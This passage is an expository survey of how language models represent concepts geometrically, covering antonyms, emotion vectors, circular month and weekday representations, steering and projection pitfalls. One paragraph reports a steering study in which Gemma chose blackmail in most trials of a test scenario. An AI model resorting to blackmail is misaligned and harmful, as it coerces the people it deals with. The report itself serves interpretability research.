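At s = 2 the cosine is 0.6, so the words are aligned. At s = 1 they are orthogonal, and at s = 0.5 the cosine is −0.6. The polarity is the same in all three cases, and only the amount of shared meaning differs.

The midpoint of the two vectors is sT. Subtracting it leaves p and −p, which have a cosine of −1. Any two different vectors would give the same result, so this does not show that "hot" and "cold" are opposites. A better test is to estimate the midpoint and the polarity direction from other pairs, such as "warm" and "cool" or "boiling" and "freezing", and then check whether "hot" and "cold" fall on opposite sides of that midpoint.

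In such a test, the cosine would be above −1 because "hot" can also mean spicy and "cold" can be an illness, so each vector has a component the other lacks. If these components have length r and are orthogonal to everything else, the cosine after subtracting sT is −1/(1 + r²), which is −0.8 for r = 0.5 and −0.1 for r = 3. Averaging many antonym pairs into a semantic axis shrinks these individual components.

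The effect of subtracting the mean also depends on which concepts go into it. Most words have nothing to do with temperature, so the mean of the whole vocabulary contains little of T. Subtracting that mean would leave the cosine between "hot" and "cold" near 0.6.

### Antonyms in language models

A language model reads words in context, which could help it separate antonyms. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, tested this on Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 pairs each of synonyms, antonyms, more general terms, more specific terms and unrelated words. Cosine similarity barely distinguished synonyms from antonyms. Pythia's embeddings showed a modest difference, which vanished in later layers. In the other two models, the cosines became nearly identical for all relations, except for a slight difference in Llama's final layer. A large component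 shared by all activations would produce this pattern.

A linear probe detected antonymy much better than cosine similarity, which barely detected it. The researchers put each pair into short sentences, such as "The word A relates to B", averaged the activations over each sentence, and trained the probe to choose among the five relations. At the best layer of Llama 3.1, it recognised 98% of the antonym pairs but only 74% of the synonyms. In GPT-2 the figures were 73% and 54%. Antonymy was the easiest of the four meaningful relations for the probe to detect.

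The probe's input came from a sentence that contained both words. Its success shows that the model represents the relation between two words when they appear together, but it is not evidence about the angle between their separate vectors. Diera and Scherp also used a sparse autoencoder to add antonymy-linked features to the activations for unrelated pairs. In Llama, the share of these pairs that the probe classified as antonyms rose by 79 percentage points. They did not test whether the added features changed the model's output text.

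Tosun, Ezerceli and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem when building a Turkish synonym database from 15 million terms. They report in *Beyond Cosine Similarity* that antonyms often pass a similarity cutoff as high as 0.85, so they trained a separate classifier to distinguish synonyms, antonyms and words from the same category.

### Mutually exclusive features

"Opposite" can refer to relations other than antonymy. A word cannot be in both French and Russian, though neither language is the opposite of the other. A statement and its negation cannot both be true. Joy and sadness are opposed, but a person can feel both at once. Opposite directions would be useful to a network for a different reason in each case.

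The 2022 toy model by Elhage and colleagues shows why exclusive features could become antipodal. Suppose the network has to store two features, x₁ and x₂, in a single dimension. It can represent one and ignore the other, or it can give them the vectors 1 and −1. In the antipodal arrangement, the stored value is x₁ − x₂ and the readings are

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

If only x₁ is active, with a value of 0.8, the readings before the ReLU are 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU turns the −0.8 into 0, so both final readings are correct. If both features have the value 0.8, they cancel and both readings are 0.

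Whether this risk is worth taking depends on how often the features are active. Suppose each feature is active with probability q, independently of the other, and has a random value uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when active. If the network ignores one feature and always outputs its average, the expected squared error is q/3 − q²/4. With the antipodal pair, errors occur only when both features are active, and the expected squared error is q²/3. The antipodal pair is better whenever q is below 4/7. At q = 0.05, its error is 0.0008, compared with 0.016 for ignoring one feature. If the two features are never active together, the antipodal pair makes no errors.

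Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on sets of features of which only one could be active at a time. These features tended to interfere with each other, especially negatively. However, independent features also tended to form antipodal pairs over a wide range of sparsity. In these networks, a feature's antipode is often just another feature that is rarely active at the same time.

This argument gives no particular reason to expect antonyms in language to be anti-aligned. "Hot" and "cold" often share a sentence, as in "hot and cold water". English "and" and French "et" rarely do, so they fit the toy model's condition better even though they mean the same thing.

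### How many vectors can oppose each other

A vector can be strongly opposed to two others only if those two are aligned with each other. Every direction has only one exact opposite, so if "heavy" and "dark" were both exactly opposite to "light", they would point in the same direction. The limit is nearly as strict for approximate opposites. If "heavy" and "dark" each have a cosine of −0.9 with "light", their cosine with each other is at least 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62, even though they are opposites of two unrelated senses of "light".

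Larger sets allow even less opposition. Take n unit vectors with an average pairwise cosine of c. The squared length of their sum is n + n(n − 1)c. Since this cannot be negative,

c ≥ −1 / (n − 1).

The limit is −1 for two vectors, −0.5 for three and −0.11 for ten.

At most d + 1 vectors in d dimensions can all have negative cosines with each other. Suppose there were d + 2 such vectors vᵢ. Appending a coordinate of 1 to each gives d + 2 vectors with d + 1 coordinates, which must be linearly dependent. So some numbers cᵢ, not all zero, add up to zero and also make the sum of all cᵢvᵢ zero. Some of the cᵢ must be positive and some negative. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives two expressions for the same vector w, each with positive weights and with no vᵢ in common. The dot product of the two expressions is the squared length of w, which cannot be negative. But if all the cosines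 were negative, this dot product would be negative too, a contradiction.

In 4,096 dimensions, up to 4,097 vectors can be pairwise anti-aligned, but their average cosine then cannot be below −1/4,096, which is far too weak to matter. If every pair must have a cosine of −0.05 or less, about three times the typical random value in 4,096 dimensions, the limit is 21 vectors. More dimensions do not raise this limit, whereas the number of nearly orthogonal vectors that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A model can therefore have thousands of opposed pairs, each on its own axis, but no large group of vectors that all noticeably oppose one another.

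For a group of n mutually exclusive features, the most even arrangement is a simplex, in which every pair has a cosine of −1/(n − 1). Three features then form a triangle in two dimensions. If one feature has a value of 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to 0. The simplex saves only one dimension whatever the size of the group, so two features need one dimension and ten need nine.

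### Negated statements

Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning while changing few of its words. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that text encoders, models that turn a whole text into one vector, give high cosine similarities to pairs such as "I go to school" and "I do not go to school". *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) used a benchmark that combines negations with antonyms, where guessing is 33.33% accurate. Older encoders averaged 33.32%, apparently because they chose the sentence with the most words in common. Newer general-purpose embeddings averaged 58.64%.

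Within a language model, negating an emotion seems to remove it rather than turn it into its opposite. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations when users said they felt an emotion and when they said they did not. In the early layers, the emotion's vector was active at the emotion word in both cases. By the late layers, its activation stayed high if the user had affirmed the emotion but dropped to nearly zero if the user had denied it. This makes sense, since a person can be neither happy nor sad.

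True and false factual statements may differ along a consistent direction. According to *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), Marks and Tegmark found in 2024 that truth has a linear structure in several model families, and that its direction carries over from one domain of facts to another. The paper also cites later evidence that probes for truthfulness transfer between similar tasks but fail on very different ones.

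Negated statements are a demanding test for such a direction, because a model may also represent whether the things a sentence mentions belong together. Let t stand for truth and a for this association, with t and a orthogonal. The distinctive parts of four statements would then be:

| Statement | Vector |
|---|---|
| Paris is in France | t + a |
| Paris is in Japan | −t − a |
| Paris is not in Japan | t − a |
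| Paris is not in France | −t + a |

The difference between true and false is 2(t + a) for the affirmative statements and 2(t − a) for the negated ones. The cosine between these differences is

(|t|² − |a|²) / (|t|² + |a|²).

This has the same form as the hot/cold formula. If association is twice as strong as truth, the cosine is −0.6, and a vector trained on affirmative statements would score false negations higher than true ones. If the two are equally strong, the differences are orthogonal and the vector does not separate true negations from false ones. The cosine is close to 1 only if the model represents truth much more strongly than association. A direction that works on affirmative statements alone could therefore be a direction for association.

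### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Some of the best evidence for opposition between concept vectors comes from Sofroniew and colleagues, who computed vectors for 171 emotions and subtracted the mean across all emotions from each. The vectors for fear and anxiety had a high cosine similarity, as did those for sadness and grief, while pairs of opposite valence, such as joy and sadness, had negative cosine similarities.

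The first principal component of the vectors explained about 27% of their variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions that also appear in an older study of human ratings, this component had a correlation of 0.81 with how pleasant people found the emotion. The second component explained about 14% of the variance and had a correlation of 0.66 with arousal, which is how intense or activated an emotion is.

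Subtracting the mean makes the average cosine only slightly negative, but it can make the cosines of some pairs much more negative. Similar emotions have large positive cosines, and negative cosines between other pairs must balance them. If the emotions formed ten equal-sized groups, and the vectors within each group were nearly identical, the average cosine between groups would be about −1/9, or −0.11, because the vectors sum to zero. This would be true even if none of the groups were opposites. So a cosine of −0.1 between two emotions is weak evidence of opposition, while −0.8 is strong evidence.

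### Replications in open models

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 27B, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first component explained 26.7% of the variance, almost the same share as in Claude, and its correlation with human ratings was 0.72. The model had not been trained as an assistant, so pretraining is enough to produce this arrangement. If the vectors have equal length, the shares of the first three components imply that the typical cosine between two emotion vectors is at least 0.3 in absolute value, compared with 0.015 for random vectors of the same dimension.

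Much of the geometry was already in the token embeddings. Hollowell replaced each story's activations with the average embedding of its tokens, which ignores word order and context. The first component still correlated at 0.48 with the ratings, and "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine of 0.96. The opposition between pleasant and unpleasant emotions therefore partly reflects which words the stories contain. For arousal, the correlation was 0.18 in the embeddings and 0.67 two thirds of the way through the model.

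Hollowell also tested the vectors on 831,703 tokens of other text. Pairs of emotions with a higher cosine tended to be active on the same tokens, and the correlation between cosine and joint activation across all pairs was 0.907. Geometry accounts for much of this correlation, so it is not fully independent confirmation. If the activations were spread evenly in all directions, the correlation between two vectors' readings would equal their cosine, whatever the vectors represented.

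*Gemotions*, a replication on a compressed version of Gemma 4 31B, lists the cosines of the most opposed pairs. Its vectors also have the mean across emotions subtracted.

| Most aligned pairs | Cosine | Most opposed pairs | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| afraid, scared | 0.974 | disturbed, smug | −0.797 |
| frightened, scared | 0.967 | disturbed, self-confident | −0.793 |
| obstinate, stubborn | 0.967 | optimistic, upset | −0.790 |
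| grateful, thankful | 0.966 | distressed, smug | −0.788 |

These oppositions are far stronger than centring alone would produce, but even the strongest is 37 degrees short of exactly opposite. The most aligned pairs are synonyms, but the most opposed pairs are not dictionary antonyms, and happy and sad are not among the ten most opposed. The opposition seems to be more between emotional disturbance and self-assurance than between each emotion and its own opposite.

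Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, examined five pairs of emotion vectors in Llama 3.1 8B: happy and sad, calm and desperate, proud and ashamed, excited and bored, and loving and hostile. Hong multiplied the vectors by the unembedding matrix before taking their dot products, which were negative for all five pairs. This shows that the two vectors in each pair push the model's word probabilities in broadly opposite directions. However, multiplying by the unembedding matrix amounts to using a different inner product, and the sign could differ under the ordinary one.

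*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found no negative cosines between opposite emotions in any of its models. Two of the lowest were 0.182 for loving and hostile in Mistral 7B and 0.322 for happy and sad in SmolLM2. According to the paper, a large shared component in the activations may have raised all the cosines. In SmolLM2, the cosine for happy and sad was 0.486 below the baseline for random activations, but emotion vectors averaged 0.451 below it, so happy and sad were only slightly less similar than an average pair of emotions. For a large set of vectors of equal length, subtracting their mean would lower the cosine of happy and sad only to about −0.05. Centring thus explains why the sign differs between this study and the others, but the opposition in SmolLM2 was also much weaker than in those studies.

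The choice of origin can matter as much within a single model. Choi and Weber found in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) that positive and negative emotions form two arms that spread out from a neutral point. For example, if neutral text is at (0, 0), joy at (1, 1) and anger at (−1, 1), the directions from neutral to joy and anger are orthogonal, but the directions from their midpoint (0, 1) are opposite. The second coordinate could stand for emotional intensity, which both emotions have and neutral text lacks. Subtracting the mean of all emotions, rather than the mean of neutral text, removes most of this shared intensity.

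### When subtracting a vector produces the opposite

Researchers often steer a model in both directions with the same vector. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), for example, subtracts the average activation for negative passages from the average for positive ones, then adds either the result or its negative to the model's activations. The two steering vectors in such experiments are opposite by construction, so their opposition is not evidence that the model's behaviour also reverses.

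At the last layer, adding a vector v to the context vector changes each token's logit, the score that the softmax turns into a probability, by the dot product of v with that token's unembedding. Suppose the unembeddings are (2, 1) for "hot", (2, −1) for "cold" and (0, 0) for "tax". Subtracting the vector for "hot" lowers the logit of "hot" by 5 and that of "cold" by 3, and leaves "tax" unchanged. "Cold" becomes more likely relative to "hot", but the two temperature words together become less likely. Subtracting only the polarity vector (0, 1) lowers the logit of "hot" by 1 and raises that of "cold" by 1. To produce the opposite, we have to subtract the part of the vector that distinguishes the two concepts and leave the part they share.

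The negative of an emotion vector would promote the tokens that the vector itself makes less likely at the output. Sofroniew and colleagues listed the five tokens that each emotion vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5 suppresses most. The list for "sad" includes "excited" and "excitement", and the list for "calm" includes "desperate". But the list for "happy" includes "anger" and "angry" and no word for sadness, and the list for "angry" includes "exciting" and "adventure" but not "calm". The negative of an emotion vector therefore seems to promote a mixture of emotions of opposite valence, not necessarily the antonym.

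If a model reads a feature through a ReLU or a similar function, subtracting the feature's vector may only switch the feature off. Once the reading is zero, subtracting more doesn't change it, but can activate whatever lies in the opposite direction. In the one-dimensional toy model, subtracting the vector of feature 1 from an empty input gives a stored value of −1, which the network reads as feature 2 at full strength. If the two features share a dimension only because they rarely occur together, the result will look arbitrary.

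Experiments on behaviour give mixed results. *Gemotions* steered Gemma in a scenario where the model could use blackmail, with 100 trials per condition. The model chose blackmail in 86% of trials without steering, 82% with the "calm" vector added and 91% with it subtracted. The changes go in opposite directions, as expected, but the nine-point difference between adding and subtracting is only about 1.9 standard errors, so it could plausibly be due to chance.

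In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with emotion vectors had the opposite effect to the one found in Claude, where positive vectors raised the model's ratings of activities and negative ones lowered them. When Hong repeated the experiment in Llama, the more strongly an emotion's activation correlated with the model's preferences before steering, the more adding its vector lowered the ratings, with a correlation of −0.962 compared with 0.85 in Claude. Hong attributes this to Llama's safety training, because positive emotions made the model reject unsafe activities more firmly, and this outweighed the other changes. The average changes were also much smaller, between about −5 and +1 rating points, compared with −300 to +200 in Claude. Hong steered at a single layer, while the original study used several, which could account for some of the difference in size.

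## Concepts arranged in circles and lines

The months repeat in a fixed order. If their vectors are evenly spaced on a circle around the origin, neighbouring months are 30 degrees apart, and January has a cosine of 0.87 with February, 0 with April and −1 with July. Each cosine reflects only how far apart two months are in the calendar, although the popular summary would call February related to January, April unrelated and July its opposite. April is at a right angle to January because it comes a quarter of a year later.

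These values also assume that the circle is centred on the origin. Researchers usually centre it by subtracting the mean of the twelve month vectors. If the months share a component twice as long as the circle's radius, the three cosines become 0.97, 0.80 and 0.60.

### Why regular co-occurrence produces a circle

Karkada and colleagues traced the circle to a regularity in text. How often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends almost entirely on the interval between them, so it is about the same for January and March as for June and August. They call this translation symmetry, because moving both months by the same amount barely changes it. In Wikipedia, co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the interval, with December and January counted as neighbours.

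With this symmetry, each row of the months' part of M*, the co-occurrence matrix whose strongest eigenmodes the word vectors keep, is the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenmodes of such a matrix are waves. To see why, give month i the angle θᵢ = 30° × i, write C(k) for the entry of two months that are k months apart, and multiply the matrix by the pattern cos(nθ). The result for month i is

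Σₖ C(k) cos(n(θᵢ + θₖ)) = cos(nθᵢ) · Σₖ C(k) cos(nθₖ),

where k runs over all twelve shifts. Expanding the left side also gives a sine term, but it cancels because C is the same for k months forward and k months back. The pattern thus comes back multiplied by a constant, as an eigenmode should. The same calculation works for sin(nθ), with the same constant. The pair with n = 1 gives each month the coordinates cos θ and sin θ, up to scale, and these form a circle.

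The four seasons make a small example. Suppose, with invented values, that M* has 1 for each season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for winter–summer and spring–autumn. One eigenmode is constant and disappears when we subtract the mean. The yearly waves (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) have the eigenvalue 1, and the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has the eigenvalue 0.2. The centred vectors are then

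- winter = (0.71, 0, 0.22)
- spring = (0, 0.71, −0.22)
- summer = (−0.71, 0, 0.22)
- autumn = (0, −0.71, −0.22)

The first two coordinates form the circle. The third is a ripple that raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn. For the months of the year, the first ripple bends the circle into a saddle. Winter and summer have a cosine of −0.82 even though they occur together exactly as often as they would by chance. They look opposed only because the average pair of seasons occurs together more often than chance.

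Faster waves have smaller amplitudes, but together they can change the angles considerably. Suppose co-occurrence follows the exponential formula that Karkada and colleagues fitted, and falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every three months of distance (an invented rate). With enough dimensions to hold all the waves, the cosines between the centred vectors are then:

| Pair | On the circle alone | With all the ripples |
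|---|---|---|
| January, February | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| January, April | 0 | −0.15 |
| January, July | −1 | −0.43 |

A plot of the first two waves would show a perfect circle in both cases, but with the ripples, January and July are far from pointing in opposite directions.

### Years and places

Years do not wrap round, so 1700 and 2020 are not neighbours. The vectors for years form a curve rather than a straight line, because co-occurrence falls exponentially as the years get further apart. Suppose the vectors have length 1 and the dot product of two years falls by a factor of 2.7 for every 50 years between them. Vectors for years 50 apart are then a distance of 1.12 from each other. On a straight line, the distance would be 2.25 for 100 years and 4.50 for 200 years, but the dot products give only 1.32 and 1.40. The curve therefore has to keep turning into new dimensions. Karkada and colleagues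 derived its shape. It is again made of waves, but they don't complete a whole number of cycles. The two strongest waves trace an open curve, and the others add ripples.

A linear probe can still read off the year, because it only needs one direction in which position grows steadily. The points (t, t²) lie on a curve, for example, but the probe vector (1, 0) recovers t exactly. With waves, the probe has to combine several coordinates. For positions x between −1 and 1,

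x = (2/π) · (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …).

The first wave accounts for 61% of the variation in x, the first three for 83% and the first ten for 94%. Representing places requires waves for both latitude and longitude, so the probe's error shrinks more slowly as it uses more components. According to Karkada and colleagues, the bound on the squared error is proportional to 1/r for r components in one dimension and to 1/√r in two.

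They checked this on word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020, using 60 randomly chosen years for training. The training error fell at about the predicted rate. With 60 components, the probe could fit all 60 training years perfectly, but its error on the other years was at its highest. So a perfect fit on the training data is not evidence that the model represents dates.

The predicted shapes also fit Gemma 2 2B well, and the deviations have identifiable causes. The curve that word vectors form for years has kinks at the two world wars, which appear so often in Wikipedia that they break the symmetry. Gemma processes years digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 get similar vectors. For US states, word vectors with few dimensions matched the map more closely than Gemma's activations did.

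### Why the circle survives without the month pairs

If the intervals between months produce the circle, removing the information about those intervals should destroy the circle. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting the 144 entries for pairs of months in the co-occurrence table to the chance level and recomputing the vectors. They describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but they deleted no text. Their change is milder than deleting sentences, which would also remove some of the months' co-occurrences with other words.

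The months still formed a circle in the right order when the vocabulary had 25,000 words and the vectors had 1,000 dimensions. The dot products between their vectors were also close to the original entries that the researchers had overwritten.

The explanation is that many other words also depend on the time of year. "Ski" is more common around December, and "beach" and "hurricane" around August. Suppose each word i has a season tᵢ at which it is most common, and that its probability at time t is

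P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is positive near the word's own season and negative far from it. If words occur independently once the time of year is fixed, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) · (1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)).

Here K depends only on how far apart the two words' seasons are. Translation symmetry therefore follows from a hidden variable the words share, the time of year, and it holds for "ski" and "beach" as well as for January and July.

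The eigenvalue of the yearly wave grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the edit changes only 144 entries. With thousands of seasonal words, the edit hardly affects the wave, and the months' positions on it follow from their co-occurrence with words like "ski". The test used fewer dimensions than words because vectors with one dimension per word could reproduce the edited entries too.

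Karkada and colleagues also repeated the edit on a tiny table with only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words. They could recover the order of the months with these words, but not with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season.

### Circles in language models and how models use them

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the first circular arrangements of concepts that affected a language model's answers. They grouped the directions of a sparse autoencoder by cosine similarity and examined the part of the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, the weekdays, the months and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle in one of these reconstructions. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months.

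The researchers then gave the models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. GPT-2 answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly, so a model can have these circles without being able to calculate with them. In Mistral and Llama 3 8B, the researchers replaced the day's position on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

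In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers by adding numbers rather than by rotating round the circle. For "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from such a question into an ordinary addition problem, the model output the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never output a month. The answer had begun to form by layer 18, but a circular arrangement of the answers appeared reliably only from layers 22 to 25.

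The two studies are compatible. Engels and colleagues changed which day or month the model started from, which would change the answer whether the model rotates or adds. Their intervention shows that later layers can use the day or month represented on the circle, but not how they calculate with it.

### One curved feature or several linear ones

Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude could count as two separate features, because knowing one is little help in predicting the other. The coordinates of a point on a circle depend on each other, since their squares must add up to the same number.

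Any point on a circle is still a weighted sum of two fixed directions, cos θ · u + sin θ · v. Engels and colleagues accept this, and call their circles linear because each lies in a small flat subspace, and non-linear only because that subspace has more than one dimension. Researchers still disagree about whether the model represents the circle as a single object or as a set of linear features whose strengths are correlated.

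Sparse autoencoders can't settle whether a concept has its own direction or lies on a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) treats an activation as a sum of points from several curved shapes, with a single direction as the simplest case. The paper shows that an autoencoder can rebuild a circle with a few directions that span its plane, or with many directions that each cover a short stretch. In the second case, a researcher studying a circle of months would find what looks like a separate linear feature for January, and would notice the circle only by comparing that feature with those for other months. Trained autoencoders tended to mix the two solutions.

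Another criterion is how the circle arose. In the word-reconstruction networks of Prieto and colleagues, the circle came from twelve separate month features that were correlated in the text, and it disappeared when the network had enough dimensions to make them orthogonal. In networks that learn modular addition (addition that wraps around like a clock), the inputs are uncorrelated, and the circle exists because the calculation requires sine and cosine values.

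*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a local test that distinguishes concepts with a single direction from concepts arranged in a circle. The tangent space at an activation consists of the directions in which activations can vary slightly from that point. If a concept has a single direction c, changing its strength moves the activation along c, so the concept's vector lies in the tangent space. On a circle around the origin, activations can only move along the circumference, at a right angle to the vector. If January is at (1, 0), for example, the tangent direction there is (0, 1), and the projection of January onto it is zero.

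If the strengths of two linear features vary freely, the representations fill a flat sheet, and both feature directions lie in its tangent space at every point. If the strengths are tied together so that the representations form a circle, each point has only one tangent direction, which changes around the circle. A strong but imperfect correlation would give something in between.

Mackey and colleagues tested the method on a small network that had learned to add modulo 53 and to copy a list of eight numbers. The network represents addition with circles and copying linearly. When the researchers kept only the tangent part of each activation, the network still copied almost perfectly, but its accuracy on addition fell to chance. Keeping only the perpendicular part preserved addition and badly damaged copying.

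They then applied the same split to three language models and used a readout tool to estimate which words each part favoured. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the tangent part gave readings at least as good as those from the full activation on all six sets of tests. For arithmetic in OLMo 2 7B, the perpendicular part did better than the full activation. Most of the content the tool can read therefore seems to be linear, with arithmetic as a partial exception. The split is only approximate for language models, because curved shapes other than circles and spheres can leave part of their vectors in the tangent space.

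Recent evidence suggests that language models represent weekdays as separate states rather than as points in continuous time. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moved the vector for Monday towards Sunday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same kind of shift in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved a day's vector by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving a day's vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a step of the same length in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

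Prompts that left the day uncertain, such as "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", did not fill the gaps between days either. The activations moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed on the line from the centre to one of the two days. Gupta and colleagues therefore describe the weekdays as seven spokes. If only the distance from the centre varies freely, a spoke is a single direction with a variable strength, and it would count as linear under the tangent test. The seven directions are still not near-orthogonal, since neighbouring ones have a cosine of about 0.6. Weekdays are discrete, so the result may not hold for continuous concepts such as colours or temperatures.

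### Adding a fixed "next month" vector

On the circle of months, January is at (1, 0) and February is at (0.87, 0.5), so the step from January to February is (−0.13, 0.5). The following table shows the result of adding this step to other months.

| Starting month | Result | Nearest month in direction |
|---|---|---|
| January (1, 0) | (0.87, 0.5) | February |
| April (0, 1) | (−0.13, 1.5) | April |
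| July (−1, 0) | (−1.13, 0.5) | June |

When the months are evenly spaced around a circle, no single vector can represent "one month later" for all of them. The vector that moves January forward to February leaves April at almost the same position around the circle and moves July back. The steps from January and July are exactly opposite, even though both move one month later. Averaging over more pairs improves the vectors for gender or language, but it makes this one worse, because the twelve steps around the circle average to zero.

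Rotating the circle of months by 30 degrees moves each month to the next, mapping (x, y) to (0.87x − 0.5y, 0.5x + 0.87y). The wave with two cycles a year has to rotate by 60 degrees, and the wave with three by 90 degrees. A fixed "later" vector works better for years than for months, because the curve of years has a consistent overall direction that a probe can find. But a long step in that direction leaves the curve, so the later layers receive an activation that does not match any year.

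In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved activations in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B from one weekday, month, letter or age to another, either in a straight line or along a curve fitted through the average activations. On the curved path, the most probable answer passed through the values in between, such as Tuesday and Wednesday on the way from Monday to Thursday. On the straight path, it jumped between values that are not neighbours, and at times unrelated words became more probable than any single value. By the researchers' measure, the straight paths took the output probabilities on average 2.8 times as far from the model's normal ones as the curved paths did.

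But following the curve does not guarantee a smooth change in the output. Gupta and colleagues also steered along the weekday circle in layer 2, before most of the model's computation. The output hardly changed near each weekday, then switched rapidly to the next one. They attribute the smooth transitions in layer 28 to that layer being close to the output, where a mixture of two days' vectors translates fairly directly into a mixture of their probabilities.

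## What two- and three-dimensional pictures get wrong

Researchers show concept vectors in two kinds of picture. A diagram, such as four arrows for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", uses coordinates that its author invented to explain an idea. A projection starts from real vectors with thousands of coordinates and reduces each one to a point on a page. Diagrams mislead because a plane has room for at most two mutually perpendicular directions, while projections leave out most of the information in the vectors, and some methods also rearrange the points.

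### Drawings of invented vectors

Many intuitions from flat drawings are wrong for a model with thousands of dimensions:

| | Plane | Three dimensions | 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions that can all be orthogonal to each other | 2 | 3 | 4,096 |
| Average absolute cosine of two random directions | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.012 |
| Points that can all be the same distance apart | 3 | 4 | 4,097 |

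A flat drawing has room for only one axis orthogonal to "king", so any two directions orthogonal to "king" are either the same or exactly opposite. In a model's 4,096-dimensional space, the directions orthogonal to "king" fill a space of 4,095 dimensions, and two random ones are nearly orthogonal to each other as well.

The usual diagram also draws the step from "king" to "queen" exactly parallel to the step from "man" to "woman", but in real models such steps are only partly parallel. In Gemma 4 E2B, the average cosine for translations is 0.207. Two arrows drawn on a page at that angle would look unrelated, but in 4,096 dimensions this cosine is about 13 times the typical value for random vectors.

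Two-dimensional drawings with many arrows exaggerate how much added concepts interfere with each other. In a plane, five evenly spread features form a pentagon, and the cosine between neighbours is 0.31. To measure this interference, Elhage and colleagues add up the squared dot products between one feature's direction and the vectors of all the other features. The total is 0 if the feature is orthogonal to the rest. If it is 1 or more, some group of other features can produce as strong a reading along that direction as the feature itself. The total is 1.5 in the pentagon but only 0.001 for five random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions, where reaching 1.5 would take about 6,100 random vectors.

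Distances vary much less in a model than in a flat picture. Two unit vectors in a plane can easily be 0.2 or 1.9 apart. In 4,096 dimensions, 95% of random pairs are between 1.39 and 1.44 apart. A plane can't reproduce this, because at most three points in it can all be the same distance apart.

### What a projection hides

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average of all the vectors, then finds the direction in which they vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at a right angle to the first, and so on. A PCA plot usually uses the first two directions as its axes, which keeps more of the variance than any other two-dimensional projection. Projection can shrink distances but never stretch them, so two points that are far apart in the plot are also far apart in the model, but two points that coincide in the plot may be far apart in the dimensions it leaves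 out.

PCA subtracts the average vector, so the centre of the plot is that average rather than the zero vector. Two words on opposite sides of the centre can therefore have aligned vectors.

Hidden coordinates can change an angle completely. Take the vectors u = (1, 0, 2) and v = (2, 0, −1). Their dot product is 2 − 2 = 0, so they are orthogonal, but a plot of two coordinates can show them in three ways:

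| Coordinates in the plot | u | v | Cosine in the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| first and second | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 |
| second and third | (0, 2) | (0, −1) | −1 |
| first and third | (1, 2) | (2, −1) | 0 |

How far a plot can mislead depends on how much it leaves out. If two vectors each have a share s of their squared length inside the plotted plane, their full cosine is

s × (cosine inside the plane) + (1 − s) × (cosine outside it).

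For centred data, the share of variance a plot captures is the average of s, weighted by squared length. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, plotted 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had turned into 768-coordinate vectors. The first two components captured 6.6% of the variance. If two paragraphs each have s = 0.066 and point in exactly the same direction in the plot, their full cosine can be anything from −0.87 to 1. If their hidden parts are unrelated, the full cosine is about 0.07. In a dataset of mouse brain cells, the first two components captured 49.1%, which raises the lower limit to −0.02.

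A PCA plot is nearly impossible to interpret if it doesn't state how much of the variance it shows. De Bodt and colleagues recommend printing each axis's share of the variance and using the same scale for both axes, because unequal scales distort angles. For example, stretching a plot to twice its width turns the orthogonal arrows (1, 1) and (−1, 1) into (2, 1) and (−2, 1), which have a cosine of −0.6.

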